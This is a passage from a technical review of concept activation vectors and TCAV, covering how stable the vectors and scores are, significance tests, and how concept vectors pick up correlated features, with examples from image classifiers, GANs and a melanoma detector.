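The classifiers agreed fairly well with people on these two attributes. The method chooses a separate change for each image, so its success rates don't apply to fixed vectors, but fixed vectors can be graded the same way. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores side effects, so a face that starts smiling and also changes hair color counts as a success.

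A face-recognition network can detect some changes that have no label. Shen and colleagues used one to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less alike. In W space, the smile edit scored 0.21 and the gender edit 0.40. Some of the gender edit's score is probably unavoidable, because people who differ in apparent gender usually look like different people.

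Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give the most thorough answer to the problem in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They wanted to measure the biases of gender classifiers by changing one attribute of a StyleGAN2 face at a time. Using a classifier to find the directions could have built the same kind of bias into the test, so they had people label the generated faces. They also used projection to reduce the overlap between directions.

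People then labeled the edited faces as well, on attributes such as age, skin tone and hair length, so a direction doesn't have to change only the intended attribute. If the edit for skin tone also shortens the hair, the labels record both changes, and the analysis can account for the difference in hair length.

The usual method, applied to photographs of members of parliament, found that the gender classifiers' errors depended on gender and skin color. But hair length was correlated with skin color in those photographs. Using the generated faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues found a different set of biases, related to gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

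## Does the same concept give the same vector and score twice?

The same concept usually doesn't give exactly the same vector and score twice, and sometimes the results aren't even roughly the same. Repeating a TCAV analysis on the same network with different random pictures, or different pictures of the concept, changes the vector. The rule that turns the vector into a score can then exaggerate a small change. Nearly all the evidence comes from classifiers.

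### Different random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much a CAV depends on the random examples. They keep the concept examples fixed, draw $N$ random ones, and fit a logistic regression, a common linear classifier, whose weights $\beta_N$ are the CAV. They assume that the vector settles on some limit $\beta_\infty$ as $N$ grows, and prove how fast it gets there:

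$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

For large $N$, the vector's deviations from the limit therefore follow a bell curve with covariance of about $\Sigma/N$. The sum of the variances of the vector's entries, which is one measure of its variability, falls in proportion to $1/N$. Ten times as many random examples give a tenth of the variance and about a third of the typical error.

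The same rate holds for the simplest kind of CAV, the difference of means. This is the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the random examples. An average of $N$ independent examples, each with variance $v$, has variance $v/N$.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked the result on four kinds of data:

- Images, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and other classifiers.
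- Tables, with the concepts "male" and "female" in a small network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- Text, with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts, in a classifier of film reviews and in SmolLM2, a small language model.
- Images combined with text, using CLIP and a second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5.

They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each size, and repeated everything ten times. In every setting they describe the decline as roughly $1/N$. But the curves they fitted also contain a constant, and for one layer of ResNet-50 it makes a big difference:

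| How the CAV was computed | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If the variance declined purely as $1/N$, it would fall by a factor of 30. With the difference of means it falls by a factor of about 21, which is fairly close. With the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, it falls by a factor of only 1.6. Training the support vector machine is itself random, which may explain part of the variance that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

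To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as the budget allows. They don't give a universal number of examples because the constants depend on the layer, the network and how the activations are scaled.

### Different concept examples

The repeated runs in a TCAV analysis all use the same concept examples. If the results agree, the choice of random pictures matters little, but another person's pictures of stripes might still give a different answer.

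For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance when both sets vary. With $M$ concept examples and $N$ random ones, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{random}}}{N} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{M}$$

Only the first term shrinks when the user adds random examples. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 along some direction and there are 30 concept examples. The CAV's variance along that direction is 0.067 with 30 random examples, 0.037 with 300, and 0.033 with an unlimited number. Concept examples are usually scarcer than random ones, since Broden, a widely used collection of labeled concept images, averages about 50 per concept. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples instead, larger sets generally gave steadier vectors in all four kinds of data.

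More examples don't help if two people collect different sorts of pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once from each of two collections of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular. Four of the concepts show the pattern:

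| Concept | Detection, ADE20k | Detection, Pascal | Cosine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.27 |
| Box | 83.0% | 80.1% | 0.09 |
| Bag | 79.4% | 75.4% | 0.01 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.02 |

Each detection figure is the probability that a vector ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. Both vectors for "rock" detect rocks well, yet they are nearly perpendicular. This could happen if the rocks in one collection are mostly cliffs, which raise one activation, and those in the other are mostly garden stones, which raise another. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then each detect rocks in their own collection but have a cosine of zero.

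Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the picture collections differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Random error probably contributes too, since each vector came from thousands of pictures but perhaps only dozens of them showed the rarer concepts. The researchers recommend choosing pictures that resemble the network's own training data.

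Labels for units also depend on the image collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 123 units of the classifier with each collection, and 60 of them got very different labels. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. GAN Dissection avoids part of this problem because it runs on the generator's own images, but its segmentation model still depends on the photographs it was trained on.

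### Generated pictures as concept examples

Concept examples are scarce, so one might use an image generator to make them. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) did this for 41 concepts in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. For each concept, they collected between 50 and 120 real images and generated 200 with each of three models. They then computed CAVs in four image classifiers.

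The average cosine between the real and generated vectors was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two vectors share a set of negative examples, which raises their cosine, so these values overstate the improvement over 0.08. If the average real image, the average generated image and the average negative example were all equally far apart, the vectors from the negative average to the other two would have a cosine of 0.5. Assuming the two vectors are about equally long, cosines of 0.54 and 0.59 mean that the average generated image is 96% and 91% as far from the average real image as either is from the negative average.

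Astolfi and colleagues drew two separate subsets of images for a concept, computed a vector from each, and found that the vectors agreed more closely for generated images than for real ones at every subset size. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated images. If a generator produces nearly the same stripes each time, the vector will be very stable but will represent only that kind of stripe.

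The choice of images sometimes changes the TCAV score as well. These are averages over two layers in each of the four classifiers, for six concepts picked to show the range:

| Concept and category | Real images | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steeple, church | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Leopard print, leopard | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
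| Spotted, dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Dotted, dalmatian | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Woven, overskirt | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

Strong, obvious concepts hold up after the switch, but the scores for "spotted" and "woven" can cross 0.5. Even when all the images are real, "spotted" scores 0.94 for dalmatians and "dotted" scores 0.17, though many people would use the words interchangeably. The "spotted" pictures came from search engines and the "dotted" ones from a collection of textures, so the example set matters more here than the word.

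Astolfi and colleagues also used an image editor to remove each concept from the pictures of its category. They then measured how far the concept's importance fell with Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV whose scores reflect the size of the effect. The average drop was 0.031 with vectors from real images and 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. Scores from the generated-image vectors therefore changed less when the concept was removed, although the result also depends on how cleanly the editor removed it.

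### How a steady vector gives an unsteady score

Some of these jumps may come from the score itself, because TCAV counts only the sign of each picture's sensitivity. Suppose a picture's gradient is (2, −1). With the CAV (0.45, 0.89), its sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, which is positive. If another set of random examples gives the CAV (0.44, 0.90), less than one degree away, the sensitivity becomes 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02, which is negative. For a picture with the gradient (2, 1), the same change moves the sensitivity only from 1.79 to 1.78, so the sign stays the same.

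More examples settle such votes very slowly. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is $\mu$ and the estimate from $N$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/N$. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a yes vote is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 54% for 100 examples and 84% for 10,000. Reaching 99% takes about 54,000. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the chance stays at 50% forever.

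Averaging over many pictures of the category might not help either, because they all use the same CAV. Suppose 40 out of 100 zebra pictures have sensitivities close to zero. If the signs of those sensitivities flipped independently, the score would have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If they all flipped together, it would be 0.2, and adding more zebra pictures wouldn't reduce it.

This is how Wenkmann and Garreau explain a result that surprised them. In most of their experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling at some point, even though the vector kept getting steadier. Their fitted curves imply these standard deviations for the score from a single run, for one layer in each case:

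| Data | How the CAV was computed | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Images, ResNet-50 | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Images with text, CLIP | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews | Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Film reviews | Difference of means | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Income, concept "female" | Support vector machine | 0.36 | 0.27 |

A single run with 300 random examples is probably enough to tell a score of 0.8 from 0.5 for the images, but it is nearly useless for the income predictor. The two rows for film reviews concern the same layer, and the fitted curve has practically no floor when the vector is computed as a difference of means. The floor is therefore not inevitable, and how the vector is computed can matter as much as the counting rule.

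### Many small runs or one large one?

Wenkmann and Garreau advise making the TCAV score more stable by averaging the scores from several runs, each with a modest number of random examples. The average of $s$ independent scores has $1/s$ of the variance of a single score. In their experiments, splitting 2,000 random examples among more runs made the averaged score steadier. Averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from the concept examples, because every run uses the same ones.

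Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting makes each vector noisier, which pushes the average score towards 0.5. Suppose there are 400 examples in total, a picture's true sensitivity is 0.1, and $\sigma$ is 1. The correct vote for this picture is yes, so its ideal score is 1.

| | Average score | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One run with 400 examples | 0.98 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
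| 16 runs with 25 examples each | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.109 |

Splitting lowers the variance but makes the total error almost five times as large. If the true sensitivity is zero, however, splitting helps, because the average score is 0.5 either way and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.016.

Their alternative, the smooth vote of α-TCAV, uses all the examples for a single CAV. Picture $i$ contributes

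$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $S_i$ is its sensitivity, $\tau_i$ is the standard error of that sensitivity, and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the vote is. For the difference of means, $\tau_i$ is easy to calculate. One takes the dot product of every example's activations with the picture's gradient. The sensitivity is the average of these numbers for the concept examples minus their average for the random ones, and $\tau_i$ is the ordinary standard error of a difference between two averages:

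$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{concept}}}{M} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{random}}}{N}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior opinion about its value. If the standard error is 0.02, a sensitivity of 0.01 gives a vote of 0.69, −0.02 gives 0.16, and 0.4 gives almost 1.

With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same average as the one from $s$ separate runs, and its variance is never larger. For a neutral picture, the variance is about a third lower. Under the bell-curve model, this score equals the average of the multi-run score over all the sets of small runs that could have produced the pooled vector. An actual split is only one of those sets, so it adds noise but no information. However, this setting also pulls the score towards 0.5, as the multi-run score does.

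Schnoor and colleagues tested both settings on photographs of birds, with ten visual attributes, ten classes and three networks. They used 40, 160 or 400 examples and drew 250 new sets for each case. The version that imitates multiple runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. Ordinary TCAV's variance fell as the number of examples grew, so these tests show a milder form of the problem than the plateaus above. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so α-TCAV may add little for someone who only wants to know which concept matters most. It is more useful for reporting a score such as 0.7, because it gives a better idea of how far to trust that number.

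The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different scores. Wenkmann and Garreau looked for the steadiest version of the yes-or-no count, and averaging is a sound way to get it. Schnoor and colleagues changed the count itself and considered bias as well as variance. Their guarantees assume that the standard errors are known, but in practice the user estimates them from the same limited examples.

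### The t-test and the permutation test

Kim and colleagues used a t-test to rule out meaningless concepts, but Pfau and colleagues found that it ruled out almost none. In GoogLeNet, they tested two pairings with no obvious connection: colors with aprons, and textures with great white sharks. The concept was statistically significant at every layer they tried, a false-positive rate of 100%.

The test is so lenient because it measures how much scores vary between runs on the same concept images, when it should measure how much they vary among meaningless vectors. Suppose the "concept" is 30 unrelated photographs. Every run uses the same 30, so the vectors will be similar, and the scores might average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 500 runs, $t$ is then about 134, which is highly significant. But a different 30 unrelated photographs might give 0.3 just as consistently. Pfau and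 colleagues report that the t-test underestimates the variance of scores among meaningless vectors, and that these vectors don't follow a normal distribution.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a somewhat better test, Welch's t-test, which compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs instead of with a fixed 0.5. This helps if the random scores are not centered on 0.5, but with enough runs a small difference will still be statistically significant.

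Pfau and colleagues propose a permutation test. They shuffle the labels that mark which examples show the concept, train a vector on the shuffled labels, and compute its score. They repeat this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real one. If shuffled scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40% of them would be at least as far from neutral as a real score of 0.8, so the concept would fail the test.

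They also combined each test with two ways of scoring, TCAV's own and that of RCAV, their fixed-step alternative. These are the false-positive rates for textures and sharks, before any correction for testing several hypotheses:

| Test | TCAV's scoring | RCAV's scoring |
|---|---:|---:|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random vectors | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

After correction, RCAV with the permutation test had no false positives for either pairing. The permutation test helps a lot, but TCAV's scoring still gives 60% false positives with it.

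I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, because they are consistent with only 15 tests (three textures at five layers), in which case 13% is two false positives. Nobody knows which positives are really false, either. A network might really lower its shark score when a picture becomes stripier, and a two-sided test would be correct to flag that. A strict test can also miss real effects. If the rest of the network is linear, every TCAV score is 0 or 1, so all the shuffled scores tie with the real one and the p-value is 1 even for a concept that matters.

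### Which results apply to generators?

The results about the vector apply to generative models, because they concern only how a set of activations or latent vectors is turned into a direction. SmolLM2 generates text, and its vectors became steadier with more random examples, as those of the other models did. Wenkmann and Garreau did not test an image generator, but their proof does not depend on what the later layers produce.

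An image generator can supply almost unlimited random examples, so the number of concept examples usually limits the vector's precision. Druc and colleagues computed their sport vector from 9 sports cars and 50 random ones. If both groups vary equally and the CAV is a difference of means, the sports cars account for about 85% of its variance, so collecting more random cars would barely help. InterFaceGAN uses thousands of automatically labeled faces on each side of a boundary, so it should have very little sampling error of this kind.

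Errors in the vector also affect an edit more gradually than they affect a TCAV score. Moving a latent vector by $\alpha v$ multiplies any error in $v$ by $\alpha$, so the error grows in proportion to the step. In TCAV, a small error can change the sign of an example's directional derivative, and therefore whether the example counts towards the score.

The findings about scores and significance tests matter for a generator only when someone measures an output and counts the signs of its changes, as Druc and colleagues did with predicted drag. Denton and colleagues instead averaged the changes in a smile detector's output, which avoids the jump in the score when a change crosses zero. The doubtful sport vector passed a t-test, but this is weak evidence for it because the test also passes textures for sharks.

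## Does a concept vector capture only its concept?

A concept vector usually captures more than its concept, even when repeated runs give almost the same vector. One reason is that most CAVs come from a linear classifier, which uses any feature that helps it tell the examples apart, including features unrelated to the concept. Another is that the example pictures show other things that tend to appear with the concept, such as grass around horses. Averaging the activations instead of training a classifier avoids the unrelated features, but the vector still captures things that appear with the concept.

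### Separating the examples or following the concept

Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes raise the first by 1 on average and don't affect the second, so the direction for stripes is (1, 0). The second activation measures brightness, and bright pictures also tend to have a higher first activation, with or without stripes. Within each group of examples, the activations have the covariance

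$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference of means is (1, 0), exactly the direction for stripes. A least-squares classifier gives a different answer:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

This vector, (1, −0.8), is about 39 degrees away from the direction for stripes, (1, 0). The classifier subtracts brightness because a high first activation could mean either stripes or a bright picture, and the second activation helps tell which. The means of the two groups are 1 apart along both vectors, but the standard deviation within each group is 1 along (1, 0) and only 0.6 along (1, −0.8). If the activations follow a bell curve and the groups are equally large, the best cutoff sorts 69% of pictures correctly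 along (1, 0) and 80% along (1, −0.8).

The classifier's vector is therefore better for detecting stripes. But moving a generator's activations along it also lowers the second activation, so the picture gets darker as the stripes appear. Moving along (1, 0) adds the stripes without changing the brightness.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, revised 2025) makes this argument about CAVs. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict the activations from the label, and they prove that for a concept that is either present or absent, the resulting vector is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept.

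They also show that a classifier's vector depends on how each activation is scaled. Suppose the concept's direction and the classifier's vector are both (1, 1), and someone multiplies the first activation by 10. The concept's direction becomes (10, 1). Refitting an ordinary logistic regression, with no penalty on large weights, divides the first weight by 10, giving (0.1, 1). The two vectors are now about 79 degrees apart, although the classifier is exactly as accurate as before.

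Such errors can produce a false TCAV score. Suppose a category's score depends only on brightness, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. The sensitivity to (1, 0) is correctly zero, since stripes don't affect the score. But the sensitivity to (1, −0.8) is −0.8 for every picture, so TCAV would indicate that stripes consistently lower the category's score. More examples wouldn't help, because the classifier would converge on the same vector.

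### Tests with a known direction

To compare the two kinds of vector in real networks, Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they controlled the concept. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin photograph collection, and they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. They could make a second version of any picture that differed only in the concept, and the change in activations between the two versions gave the true direction for that picture.

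The difference of means had a significantly higher cosine with the true direction than the vector from a support vector machine did, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand brought the support vector machine's vectors closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was still better aligned.

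This measure of alignment favors the difference of means, because the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. Pahde and colleagues also ran a more independent test, of whether the vectors are useful. They retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp vector, so that the networks would stop using the timestamp as a clue. On skin photographs that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the correction, 30% to 37% after correction with four kinds of classifier vector, and 69% with the difference of means. On clean photographs, accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%.

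The advantage was smaller in other networks. In ResNet18, the difference of means raised accuracy on timestamped photographs from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean ones from 84% to 76%. When the same network had to ignore brightness in the X-rays, logistic regression did better, with 74% against 67%.

The bird classes also allow a test of TCAV, because the network has to use the part that defines each class. Difference-of-means vectors gave scores as far from the neutral 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. Classifier vectors did so only in ResNet18. For some wing concepts in VGG16, noise from irrelevant parts of the picture outweighed the correct signal at the wing and gave the overall sensitivity the wrong sign.

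Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier vectors for detecting a concept, for example in a model that scores a picture on many concepts and then predicts its category from those scores.

### Things that accompany the concept

The difference of means gave the right answer for stripes because the striped and unstriped pictures had the same average brightness. It gives a wrong answer when the groups also differ in something else, as they would in the toy W space from the section on GANSpace, where head turn and hair length each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 3.

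Suppose we split bell-shaped data from this space into heads turned more than average and heads turned less. The difference of means points along (5, 3), so an edit along it adds 0.6 units of hair for each unit of head turn. The least-squares classifier multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives (1, 0), a direction that turns the head alone. Its correction for the second coordinate spoiled the stripes edit, but here it removes the unwanted change in hair.

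So neither method is always better for editing a generator. The choice should matter little in a GAN's random input space, where the distribution is isotropic and a least-squares classifier therefore gives the same direction as the difference of means. It matters more in W space and in a layer's activations, where the coordinates are correlated.

The necktie vector that added a mustache and eyeglasses to faces was a difference of means. Erogullari and colleagues measured the same problem in a classifier for blond hair. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond training pictures and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the activations while the network ran. When that direction was an ordinary difference of means, accuracy rose slightly on pictures with a timestamp but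 fell substantially on clean ones, so the subtraction had also removed information the network needed. The network did well on both kinds of picture when the vectors were trained to be nearly perpendicular to those for other concepts.

Another remedy is to choose examples so that correlated attributes are equally common with and without the concept. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) computes a smile vector as a difference of means from celebrity photographs and reports that it also captured gender. Repeating some of the photographs until smiling and gender were balanced removed the bias. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) similarly balances generated faces to keep the eyeglasses direction from also changing age and gender.

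If the effects are linear and every attribute that tends to occur with the concept is balanced, the difference of means is exactly the edit that changes only the concept. Denton and colleagues balanced gender as well as smiling, hoping to also separate the many attributes that go with gender. *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), which edits race and other attributes in profile photographs, also subtracts averages after balancing the labeled attributes. But if an unlabeled attribute, such as the lighting or the background, tends to occur with the concept, it stays in the vector.

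### How much of a "horse" vector is horse?

Much of the concept vector for an everyday object can come from things that usually appear with it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed vectors for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, another image classifier, using 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. To see how much the vectors relied on the surroundings, they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random scenes. They also calculated what share of the evidence for each object came from the area it occupied.

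| How they computed the vector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside the object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Fitted to outlines of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first two methods lost most of their ability to detect the object. Pasted backgrounds may also confuse the network because they look unnatural, but the vectors fitted to outlines lost much less of that ability. The difference of means also stopped improving as the number of examples grew. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to classify that picture correctly.

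These results are compatible with those from Pahde and colleagues because the concepts were different. Few other features regularly appear with a timestamp pasted onto a photograph, so the main problem is that the classifier uses unrelated features. A horse nearly always appears in a particular kind of scene, and averaging doesn't remove that scene from the concept vector.

In another experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept, collected pictures that it wrongly classified as showing the concept, and trained a second classifier to tell these false positives from other negative pictures. The second classifier was trained without any examples of the concept, yet it detected the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

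High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents its concept. The experiment is weaker evidence that the first classifier relied on companions, because the mistakes were selected for having activations far along the first vector. Even if that vector represented only horses, a second vector trained on mistakes such as cows or donkeys would probably point in a similar direction. The test with new backgrounds doesn't have this problem.

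### Different layers, different effects

A user who computes a vector for stripes at two layers would like both to have the same effect on the network. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues show in *Explaining Explainability* that this is almost never possible. If $f$ is the part of the network between the layers, the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same effect only if, for every picture's activations $a$,

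$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats whenever the activations move by $v_1$. Ordinary layers don't meet this condition. Many replace negative numbers with zero, for instance. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ fits both cases.

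To see how this affects TCAV, Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a set of computer-drawn pictures that each contain several simple objects. They control each object's color, shape, texture and position and define the categories, so they know which concepts an accurate network should use. In one network, the shape vectors detected their concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Yet judging by its TCAV score, "cross" had a positive influence on the category "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

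They found a similar problem with photographs. In one late layer of a ResNet50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard", but at earlier layers the network seemed insensitive to them. To see how common such disagreements are, they checked whether each layer's score was above or below the average for random vectors:

$$\text{consistency} = \left|\,2\left(\text{share of layers above} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

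This measure is 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. For 23% of the combinations of concept and category in Elements and 14% of those in the photographs, it was 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Most results would therefore hold in a different layer, but a user who tests only one layer can't know whether a particular result is among them.

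### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues also used Elements to show how entanglement develops. They trained one network on pictures in which every combination of color and shape was equally likely, a second on pictures in which only triangles could be red, and a third on pictures in which all triangles and nothing else were red. The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, the two vectors were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

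Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative cosine similarity. An object can have only one color, so the vector for "red" also stood for "not blue" and "not green".

In the second network, "red" had a high TCAV score for the category "striped triangles", though color is not part of the definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use color, because it recognized all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, including those that weren't red. But using color would never have caused a mistake, since anything red and striped in these pictures had to be a striped triangle. The high score could be a side effect of the similar vectors, or the network could use red as evidence for a triangle. Pictures of red striped squares would help settle the question, but the dataset has none.

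### Stripes on the left

At a convolutional layer, a CAV normally has a separate weight for each unit at each position. It can therefore represent stripes in one part of the picture only. Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by computing the length of the vector at each position:

$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{c,h,w}^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the units and $(h, w)$ is the position. When all the example pictures had stripes on the left, the values were high on the left and close to zero elsewhere. A TCAV score from such a vector ignores most of the right half of the picture.

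A concept vector that also captures position can be useful if the user knows that it does. For the category "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while vectors for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. Comparing the two showed that the network had learned that position matters.

A concept vector's unintended dependence on position can mislead. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky in a corner suggests an outdoor scene. Giving each unit the same weight at every position made this reliance less common. It also raised the classifier vectors' accuracy on new backgrounds, though only from 55.1% to 57.1%. But the same restriction would prevent anyone from discovering that a network responds to triangles only on the left.

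### A check on skin-cancer concepts

Nicolson and colleagues tried their advice on a network that detects melanoma. They computed vectors for 12 medical concepts that experts had labeled, such as irregular streaks, and for three things that shouldn't affect the diagnosis: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders. Each concept had 70 example images.

The medical vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate with random pictures as negative examples, and 60% to 75% accurate with pictures in which an expert had marked the feature as absent. The TCAV scores looked convincing with both sets. They mostly agreed across layers, and they were high for melanoma on the irregular features that doctors associate with it.

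The vectors themselves looked much less convincing. When the negative examples were pictures without the feature, the vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. The vector for regular blood-vessel structures had a positive cosine similarity (0.11) only with the vector for irregular ones. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative examples caused this, and conclude that neither set of medical vectors gives meaningful scores.

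The two vectors may also be similar simply because both contrast pictures of structures, regular or irregular, with pictures that show none, so both should partly represent "structures are present". Contrasting regular with irregular pictures directly, as in a relative CAV, would better test whether the network distinguishes them. Under either explanation, a user who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the network uses the two concepts as a doctor would.

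The other three concepts were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80% to 90%. The vector for dark borders was strongest along the top of the picture, probably because the example pictures were lopsided. Flipping some of them at random improved its accuracy. The results for the ruler remained inconclusive. A ruler appeared to count towards melanoma at one layer and against it at another, although the vectors at the two layers were almost equally accurate.

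Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks:

- Compute the vector at several layers, not just one.
- Compare the vectors for related concepts, to see whether those that should be similar or opposed really are.
- Map the length of the vector across the picture.

Nicolson and colleagues stress that these problems are not a reason to give up CAVs, and that one of them can even be useful, as the vectors for stripes on the left and right show. This seems fair, but the checks can only reveal that something is wrong. In the melanoma case, the researchers discarded the medical scores because of the checks, which did not provide better ones.

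### High scores without influence

Even a careful user may find that two concepts occur together so often that the vectors can't separate them. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, argue that the solution is to change the concept in the picture and see what the network does. The paper's four authors include Kim, one of TCAV's creators. They define the causal effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier's output $f$ as

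$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid do(C = 0)]$$

The notation $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to a picture and leaving everything else unchanged. Existing pictures with and without the concept also differ in whatever accompanies it, so comparing them does not isolate the concept.

Goyal and colleagues' simplest example is a network that distinguishes horizontal from vertical bars. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore color. When they changed a bar's color, the network's classification stayed the same, so the causal effect was zero. But TCAV gave color a score of 1.0, which they attribute to the correlation between color and category. If most of the red examples are horizontal bars, the vector for "red" will also point towards "horizontal".

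In a more realistic test, they pasted the same object into photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a network to tell the two kinds of room apart. Since they controlled the pasting, they could measure the object's true effect on the "bathroom" output:

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect | Estimate from generated pictures | TCAV score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
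| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

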